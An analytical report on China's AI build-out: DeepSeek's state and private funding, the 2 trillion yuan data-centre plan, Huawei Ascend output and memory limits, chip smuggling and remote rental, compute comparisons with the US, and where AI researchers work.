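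The lower figure for DeepSeek's June valuation is probably more accurate. The company register shows that the National AI Fund holds about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Caixin puts the fund's investment at 980 million yuan, which implies a valuation of about 350 billion yuan.

The state contributed much more in October. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-backed broker, each supplied about 7.7 percent of the money, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Together they supplied about 16 billion yuan, 16 times what the National AI Fund had paid in June. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

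Counting both rounds, the state supplied at least a tenth of the 155 billion yuan. The true share is higher, because that figure leaves out China Telecom's investment and some of the private funds probably have state investors. But most of the money seems to have come from private companies, private funds and Liang.

The October round also moved very quickly. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan, then doubled its target because so many investors were interested. The final amount was well above the size of the entire National AI Fund. Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint for a lab with DeepSeek's reputation, and a larger government fund would have added little.

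### Who can vote

Liang accepted this money without giving up control. In the June round, most outside investors put their money into a limited partnership that owns the DeepSeek shares. Liang manages the partnership, so he decides how to vote those shares. The investors receive financial information and can take part in later rounds, but can't sell for five years, according to Lieyunwang's *DeepSeek首轮融资超500亿 创中国AI融资纪录* (2026). Liang's team also asked who was behind each fund that wanted to invest.

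Unlike the other investors, the National AI Fund reportedly bought its shares directly, received voting rights and can sell before the five-year lock-up ends. The company register confirms the direct holding, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the other terms, and accounts of them differ. Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) says Liang has 84.29 percent of the economic interest and all of the votes, but also says the fund can vote on matters related to computing power. Both statements can be true only if the fund's vote is limited to those matters.

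A 0.28 percent stake with ordinary voting rights can't decide anything. The stake would matter if it came with a veto, as the state's small stakes in internet companies do, but none of the reports mentions one. A veto over computing power could let officials decide whether DeepSeek trains on Chinese or American chips, or where it builds. Even without shares, officials have plenty of influence through licences, electricity and access to chips.

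These terms are almost the reverse of what most Chinese start-ups get. A typical founder has to buy investors out if the company misses a deadline, while DeepSeek's investors have to wait at least five years. According to Jiang, Liang told them in May that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Few founders could insist on such terms, so the deal is little guide to how state investors would treat a weaker lab.

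The October investors also invested through a partnership, which now holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether they accepted the same terms. If Liang bought none of the new shares, his economic interest would have fallen to about 70 percent, still far more than he needs for control.

### Moonshot and smaller stakes

The state's part in Moonshot is harder to measure. Caixin reports that the National AI Fund took part in a round that valued the company at $35 billion, while Zhantou Guancha says the fund led the round. If so, the fund was a much more important investor in Moonshot than in DeepSeek. Neither account gives the amount the fund invested or the voting terms.

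The Kling deal is better documented because Kling's parent, Kuaishou, is listed in Hong Kong and had to announce it. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports that the fund agreed to pay 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of Kling's Chinese business. The fund also owns 0.8 percent of the speech and language company iFlytek, 3.81 percent of the robot maker Deep Robotics and 8.95 percent of the security firm Chaitin. The fund backs many kinds of AI, which fits the AI Plus policy better than a race to AGI.

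Cities invest too. In October 2026 state-backed investors in Hangzhou put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). The investment equaled less than 1 percent of DeepSeek's October round.

State firms may prove more useful investors than any of the funds, because they can also be customers and suppliers. China Mobile set up a 26 billion yuan fund in 2022, and about 43 of its 58 investments are in AI, quantum technology and robotics. It has since developed products with some of the companies it backs. China Mobile also runs data centres, so its stake in DeepSeek could lead to a deal for computing power, though there is no public sign of one yet.

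The National AI Fund is small compared with total investment in Chinese AI. Investors put more than 300 billion yuan into the sector in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). The fund's disclosed investments over 21 months come to less than 2 percent of that half-year total.

### The 2 trillion yuan data-centre plan

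In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. The NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan for connected computing hubs across the country. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the hubs, and at least 80 percent of the chips would have to be Chinese.

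Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had given the same figure in January 2025. When the NDRC, MIIT and the national data bureau launched guidelines on data infrastructure that month, they expected the programme to lead to total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years.

The earlier wording describes all the investment officials hoped to see, from companies as well as the state. Nobody had set aside 2 trillion yuan of public money. The matching totals suggest, but don't prove, that the June report describes the same plan. The report could still contain something new, since a rule on Chinese chips and a leading role for the state telecoms firms would both change what gets built.

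The 80 percent rule would guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market, much as the approved list did for battery makers. It would also tie the pace of construction to the number of usable chips those companies can make. How officials would measure the 80 percent is unclear. If they count chips, the other 20 percent could be powerful foreign ones that supply much more than a fifth of the computing power.

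Construction of the computing network was already under way in June, while the blueprint was still a draft. In April a top-level decision made the network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecoms, city pipelines and logistics. By June China had 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity for AI, 177 percent more than a year earlier, and officials had approved 17 regional nodes to connect it, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The total measures how fast the installed chips could run, not how much they are used or whether anyone could use them to train a leading model.

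In terms of the six stages, AI data centres went from an official investment forecast to a large increase in physical capacity in about 18 months. That is fast, but much of the new capacity must have come from private companies and from projects already under way in January 2025.

### Chinese and American capital spending

The plan averages 400 billion yuan a year, or about $59 billion. Trivium China calls this "peanuts" compared with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were due to invest in 2026.

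The comparison leaves out the big Chinese internet companies. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Tencent reported capital spending of 76.8 billion yuan for 2024. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026.

| Investor | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Data-centre plan, yearly average | 59 |
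| Alibaba, yearly average of its 2025 promise | 19 |
| Tencent, 2024 | 11 |
| ByteDance, 2026 plan | 24 |
| Largest US cloud companies, 2026 | 760 |

The three companies' figures are from different years and are probably too low for 2026. Some of their spending may also be part of the 2 trillion yuan. Even without any overlap, the Chinese total would be about $113 billion, or 15 percent of the American total. If the three companies had since doubled their spending, that share would rise to about 22 percent.

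Neither side's figure covers only AI. Amazon's capital spending, for instance, includes warehouses. Buildings also tend to be cheaper in China, so spending on them buys more there. But these adjustments are too small to close a gap this large.

Matching the American companies would cost Beijing about as much each year as Kennedy's estimate for all of China's industrial policy, roughly $700 billion. Beijing could afford to double or triple the data-centre plan if AGI became a much higher priority, but it would probably have trouble buying enough chips long before it reached the American total.

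### Surplus models and dissolved firms

China had at least 130 language models by mid-2023, which was the first sign of crowding. Wang reports that many of their developers have since closed, changed business or raised money at a lower valuation. Much of the money was private, so state capital made up only part of the waste.

The Chinese labs that survived have done well. In February 2026, Chinese models handled more text than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. A month later, Chinese models made up about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Both services attract people who want cheap or open models, so these figures overstate China's share of the whole market, but they do show that Chinese labs found users who were free to choose other models.

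Roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years, but this is weak evidence of waste. MIIT counted only about 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, so the 80,000 figure must be based on a far looser definition, perhaps any firm that mentioned AI when it registered. Most of these firms probably never had much money or many staff, and there is no estimate of how much state money they received.

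Data centres are a more serious problem, because each one ties up a building, a power supply and ageing chips. Developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and cancelled over 100. Cancelling a project at the planning stage costs little, but many finished centres have stood idle or run at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity since the 2023 boom. There are no reliable figures for what these centres cost or how many the state owns.

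In August 2025 an NDRC official promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI and said that provinces should build on their own strengths, Fortune reported. The NDRC has since made it harder to get approval for new data centres. This is consistent with the plan for a national network, since Beijing seems to want fewer centres built by cities and more built by a few state firms that it can supervise.

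### Why chips are idle during a shortage

China can have both too many data centres and too few chips because the idle centres mostly can't do the work for which chips are scarce.

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips that constantly exchange results, so they need to sit close together on a very fast network. If 100 cities each had a centre with 1,000 chips and used a quarter of them, 75,000 chips would be idle, but no lab could use them as a single cluster. Many of the chips would also be too weak for the job, a problem Study Times noted in the centres that local state companies built.

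Location is another problem. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme was supposed to send heavy computing work to western provinces, where power is cheap, but many of the projects proposed in 2023 and 2024 were outside those provinces. Distance matters little for training, which can run for weeks with no customer waiting, but it can slow services that must respond immediately to users in the east. A western centre with chips too weak for training may therefore have few customers for other work.

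Software adds to the difficulty, because most developers have written their programs for Nvidia chips and moving them to Chinese ones takes time. This may be getting easier, as Lieyunwang reports that DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 with versions already adapted to chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon. Three months later, Huxiu still described DeepSeek's methods as suited only to high-end Nvidia chips, so the adapted versions may not yet run as well as those for Nvidia chips.

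The national computing network could use some idle capacity by sending small jobs to whichever centre has room. A factory running an existing model a few thousand times a day doesn't need a huge cluster. Filling idle capacity this way would help AI Plus more than it would help the labs trying to build the best models.

The leading labs would rather have their own large clusters. DeepSeek is reportedly building a big data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and computing power was the main reason for its October fundraising, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). Its new investors have given it enough money for now, but it still has to obtain the chips.

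## Turning money into computing power

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips, the Ascend 950DT, at its data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Huawei will probably make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek alone could use half the year's supply.

Chinese companies can get computing power by buying Chinese chips, importing foreign ones legally, smuggling them or renting them abroad. Analysts add these together by converting every chip into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. A chip that does half as many calculations a second counts as half an H100-equivalent. The measure leaves out memory, networks and software, so it tends to overstate how useful Chinese chips are.

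### From wafers to processors

A chip plant prints many processors on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. In its 2025 study *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for 7nm and more advanced chips would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own plants.

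Many of the dies don't work, and large dies fail more often because each one covers more of the wafer's defects. A simple formula gives the yield:

Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. SMIC's true yields are secret, but the research organisation Epoch AI works through an example in *Will Huawei Catch Up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). It assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies. Those are roughly the die sizes in Huawei's new Ascend 950 and older 910C, respectively, which probably explains why Huawei made the newer dies smaller.

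Suppose SMIC uses 20,000 wafers a month, a third of its 2026 capacity, for the Ascend 950. Each chip contains two dies. For earlier Ascend chips, Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent survive packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory into a finished chip.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 20,000 × 12 | 240,000 |
| Dies on each wafer | 300 mm wafer, 400 mm² dies | 143 |
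| Working dies per wafer | 143 × 35% | 50 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 50 ÷ 2 × 80% | 20 |
| Finished chips a year | 240,000 × 20 | 4.8 million |
| H100-equivalents a year | 4.8 million × 0.5 | 2.4 million |

Huawei's actual output is much lower. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, with a total computing power equivalent to 880,000 H100s. About 1.07 million of the 2026 chips would be Ascend 950s, which would take only 4,500 wafers a month at the yields above, or 9,000 if yields were half as good. SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for Huawei's rivals, but its wafer supply doesn't seem to be Huawei's main constraint.

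The estimate of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report and is well above Huawei's plans from a year earlier. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) reports that people familiar with those plans told Bloomberg that Huawei would make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. That would have been enough for about 800,000 two-die chips.

Huawei's rivals include Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that they and Huawei now supply more than half of China's AI chip market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute China produces. If that share holds for 2026, the rivals will add roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents, for a national total of about 1.1 million.

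Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei, and Nvidia's chips will have the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Its B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit calculations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950. SMIC's best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, so Nvidia's lead per chip will grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September 2026, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

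Huawei compares better once price is taken into account. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's chip still provides 3.4 times as much raw speed per dollar. The two chips provide equal memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some of the work of running a finished model. A government willing to overspend could therefore accept Huawei's prices, but too few chips would be available to buy.

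The United States has other suppliers besides Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's own AI chips with computing power equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make that year.

### Memory

An AI processor has to fetch data constantly, so the best chips sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks from foreign suppliers in late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect. Each 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

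The table shows how much Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory. In the last column, each 950 counts as half an H100-equivalent and each 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
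| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about a seventh of the total comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR to work around the shortage. The chip suits the first stage of answering, when the model processes the user's text, because that stage needs a lot of calculation but less memory traffic. It is much less suited to generating the answer, when the processor has to read the model from memory repeatedly.

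The memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that it was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expects that to rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend chip, so much of the 2026 expansion won't produce chips until 2027. Chinese HBM is also about two generations behind the best. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stall or even fall until CXMT catches up with demand.

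Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output will provide almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, the gap in HBM supply should shrink to 11 times, while the gap in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times. Better memory supply would therefore leave weak processors as Huawei's main problem.

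HBM isn't the only limit on shipments, though. Huawei reportedly plans to ship only 750,000 of its 950PR chips, which need no HBM, even though SMIC seems to have wafers to spare. Packaging capacity may be short, SMIC's yields may be worse than in the example, or customers may not want many chips with slow memory. Public evidence doesn't show which of these matters most.

Beijing could try to speed up HBM production by telling CXMT to convert more of its existing lines to HBM, which takes less than a tenth of its DRAM wafers in 2026. Phone and computer makers would then get less memory during a severe worldwide shortage. CXMT would also need more die-stacking equipment, some of which is covered by US export controls. Money is probably not CXMT's main difficulty, since SemiAnalysis expected its planned stock market listing to be the largest ever by a Chinese chip company.

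### Buying and smuggling foreign chips

Legal imports were once China's easiest source of AI chips. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules, before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. The chips provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, at roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. A B300 at $40,000 provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents, at $16,000 per H100-equivalent. The H20 has fast memory, so it is more useful for running models than this comparison suggests, but Chinese buyers still paid heavily for computing power under export controls.

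Since January 2026 the US Commerce Department has considered licences for somewhat better chips case by case. Forkast reports that a chip qualifies only if its processing power is below a set limit and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B300, at 8,000 gigabytes a second, does not. The seller must also meet six conditions, including independent laboratory reviews and caps on shipments.

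One condition for exporting chips to China is that the seller must show the exports won't reduce the supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that chip production is already holding back data-centre construction. This shortage probably makes the condition especially hard to meet for H200 sales.

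After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports itself. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's position in China has "dropped to zero". Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, and Hart found them avoiding American chips more generally.

A change of policy on both sides could greatly increase China's computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

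Smuggling has partly filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025.

The estimate combines two methods. One adds up public allegations of diverted chips, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of that comes from one US indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. The researchers reduce the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scale it up because most smuggling probably goes undetected. They assume investigators detect about a quarter of it, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent, and arrive at 530,000 H100-equivalents.

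The other method multiplies the likely number of sellers in the Chinese grey market, where journalists have found dozens, by their likely sales. This gives 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses about things nobody has observed, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring. An earlier ChinaTalk estimate was 452,000.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

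Chinese firms also smuggle HBM, but they would need to smuggle an enormous amount to close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even smuggling ten times China's own expected 2028 supply, costing over $40 billion, would raise Huawei's output that year to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Renting computers abroad

A Chinese lab can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in, say, a Malaysian data centre and working on them over the internet. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if the customer wasn't on a sanctions list and the use wasn't prohibited.

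Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is high because American cloud companies hold about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, and none of them publishes how much its Chinese customers use. A South China Morning Post report, which the Russian technology site ServerNews summarised in October 2026, put Chinese access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

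That forecast came just before the rules changed. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's effect will depend largely on how many licences officials grant and whether they can identify the real customers.

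The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major models, twice as long as now, if it loses this access entirely. The article relies on unnamed sources and describes the worst case. Moonshot could replace some of its rented chips with Huawei's, but if the estimate of 1 million is right, replacing all the chips that Chinese companies rent would take more than a year of Huawei's output.

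### Power and buildings

China can expand its electricity supply and construction much more easily. In the United States, limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly delay new data centres (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). However, American data centres currently use more power. ARI's *The Weakest Link* puts their 2024 consumption at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours, compared with 140 in China.

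According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the computers at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, use about 170 megawatts to provide 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 chip output would need about 1.8 gigawatts, not counting cooling. China installed 315 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025 alone. Even if nights and clouds reduce their average output to a seventh of that, they supply about 25 times what the chips would use.

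Electricity would matter more if China had more chips. To match Nvidia's 2026 output with chips like those at Horinger, China would need almost 50 gigawatts, and the next year's chips would need the same amount again.

Buildings are easy to fund but not especially quick to build. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was running in June 2025. Two more followed in May and August 2026. On average, the Horinger buildings took about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation, though a similar one at Wuhu took about 18 months. Some of that time may have been spent waiting for chips.

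China's many idle data centres could save some of this time, but they would often need a refit first. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). At Horinger, one group of buildings looks almost identical to the AI buildings from above but has far fewer cooling towers, so it probably can't house powerful AI chips.

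Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has cost $6.4 billion so far, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the data-centre plan's average of $59 billion a year would pay for about 750,000 H100-equivalents, close to Huawei's entire output for 2026. Epoch AI seems to apply the same cost per megawatt at every stage of construction, so Huawei may be paying less. If so, the plan has enough money to buy more chips than Huawei can supply.

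### Making up for weak chips with large clusters

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker processors by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix system does the same with 384, and its new SuperPoD is supposed to link 8,192. On paper, one SuperPoD provides about 4,100 H100-equivalents, compared with 180 for a rack of Nvidia's current chips.

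The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because Huawei can't give 8,192 chips full-speed links to one another. It groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data travelling between distant chips has to share busier connections, which can leave processors idle while they wait. The extra switches and optical links also use electricity, take up space and add more parts that can break down.

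Programmers can avoid much of this delay by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. This works best for models divided into many "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model more memory, and most messages between them are tiny. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well the SuperPoD performs on other work.

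Software also affects how much of a chip's speed a lab can use. Changing the program that ran the model raised output almost fivefold in one test of Nvidia's hardware. Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

There has been progress since then. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. More use should also improve CANN, because labs find faults that Huawei can fix. But Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts they will for at least the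 next few years.

The largest Chinese sites are still far behind the largest American one. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's computing power by counting the cooling units in satellite photographs, working out how much heat they could remove, and combining this with Huawei's chip sales. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. They searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 14 times as many as Horinger.

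### How much each country has

The best estimate of the overall balance, based on customs records and chip production figures, comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It reports that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. These shares count chips by location, so China's excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the American share excludes the many chips that American companies own in other countries.

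Epoch AI's smuggling study also implies that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 300,000 allegedly smuggled equalled about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made, so legal purchases and domestic production came to around 1.2 million. The rest is the estimate for smuggling, which is higher than the alleged amount.

Two ChinaTalk analysts estimated China's compute in different ways and didn't share their results until both had finished. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the supply by adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and estimated cloud rental. The second analysis estimated how many chips China's AI industry would need for the work it does. The results were almost identical, though the second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and warns that both could be wrong.

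*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* found a gap of only about three to one, but it counted chips without adjusting for their speed and assumed that Nvidia would keep delivering weakened chips to China through 2025.

| Estimate | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
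| Epoch AI, imports | About 10% | 72% | Share of world AI compute since 2022 |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | 1.5 to 2.8 million | | H100-equivalents in China, end of 2025 |
| ChinaTalk, supply | 2.7 million | | H100-equivalents, including rental |
| ChinaTalk, demand | 2.8 million | | H100-equivalents needed for China's AI work |
| Parrack | 1 | 9 | Ratio of AI compute |
| CSIS | 4.6 million | 14.3 million | Forecast number of chips, end of 2025 |

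China's official total is consistent with the lower figures. Officials reported 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, which would be about 2.2 million H100-equivalents if measured in 16-bit calculations, as Chinese statistics usually are. The industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, according to Hart. Reaching that target would require growth of about 45 percent a year. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing by about 150 percent a year, so China's share of the world's AI computing power could fall even if it meets the target.

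Because of that growth, any estimate goes out of date quickly. China might have about 3.5 million by the end of 2026. This rough estimate adds 1.1 million from domestic chips to its 1.9 million, plus perhaps half a million if smuggling continued at its 2025 rate. The United States had about 15 million at the end of 2025, and 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output would bring it to about 32 million, even without Google's chips. The ratio would again be about nine to one, but smuggling alone could change China's total by a million in either direction.

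CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab, and one well-supplied lab could indeed be enough to build a leading model. But at the time of CSIS's comparison, the largest American training cluster had about 100,000 chips. Matching Colossus 2 would now take about a third of China's entire stock, which is scattered across the country and which other users already depend on.

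### What money can speed up

Some of these inputs respond to money much sooner than others.

| Input | Time to get more | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rented foreign chips | Months | US licences |
| Imported H200s | Months | Permission from Washington and Beijing |
| Ascends from existing plants | About 8 months | Memory and packaging |
| Power and AI buildings | 18 to 24 months | Chips to put in them |
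| Chinese HBM | 2 to 3 years for a large increase | Stacking equipment, better yields |
| Advanced wafers | Several years for a new plant | Foreign chipmaking tools |
| Denser processors | After 2030 | Better lithography, or a way to stack processors |

Within a year, Beijing could refit idle data centres, order more Ascend chips from existing plants and pay labs to adapt their software. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips. Extra chips ordered in January would therefore be ready around September, and only if Huawei had memory for them. Beijing could also take chips from ordinary companies and give them to a leading lab. That would be the fastest way to build one very large cluster, though it would not increase the total number of chips in China.

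New chip plants, HBM lines and better processors take several years, and more money can't shorten that by much. CNAS notes that even the world's leading suppliers need years to add manufacturing capacity. SMIC and CXMT have less experience and also have to work around export controls.

The largest quick gains depend on foreign governments. Three million H200 chips would nearly double China's computing power, and Beijing could afford them, at least if each cost no more than a B300. Beijing could drop its own resistance to American chips at any time, but it would still need US licences to buy that many, and American companies want those chips too.

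## The supply of AI researchers

Even three million H200s would be of little use without people who can train a leading model on them. Probably only a few hundred people worldwide have led frontier training runs. Far more researchers run experiments and publish papers. Chip and systems engineers design and make the processors, and keep thousands of them working together. High pay can attract any of these people, but they learn to lead huge training runs mostly by working on huge clusters, and China has few such clusters.

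### Where the researchers work

The best-known counts use papers from NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, took a random sample of 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019 and looked up their 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin, and repeated the exercise in 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from December 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The earlier employment figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

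| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | 50% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Those with a Chinese first degree who stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The American share fell because the conference grew, not because researchers left en masse. Scaling up the samples gives about 5,500 author places in 2019 and 35,000 in 2025, counting someone with two papers twice. By this estimate, places at American institutions rose from about 3,200 to 11,000, and those at Chinese institutions from about 600 to 13,000. The Economist calculates that top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend continues.

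A NeurIPS paper shows that someone had an idea that reviewers considered new and sound, but not that they can keep a training run going for weeks on tens of thousands of chips. Counts of NeurIPS papers probably also understate the number of Americans at the frontier, because the leading American labs keep much of their work secret. Chinese academics often need conference papers to get promoted, and Chinese labs that release their models have less reason to hide their methods. The figures are therefore good evidence about the wider pool of researchers but poor evidence about the few hundred at the top.

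Broader counts differ on which country has the most AI researchers. The data firm Digital Science finds more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. The two must be counting different people. Students make up 47 percent of Digital Science's Chinese total, compared with about 30 percent in the West, so any Chinese lead in experienced researchers is smaller.

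### Who stays in America

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79 to 92 percent. The observed 87 percent is close to the historical rate. A CSET study cited by The New York Times found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

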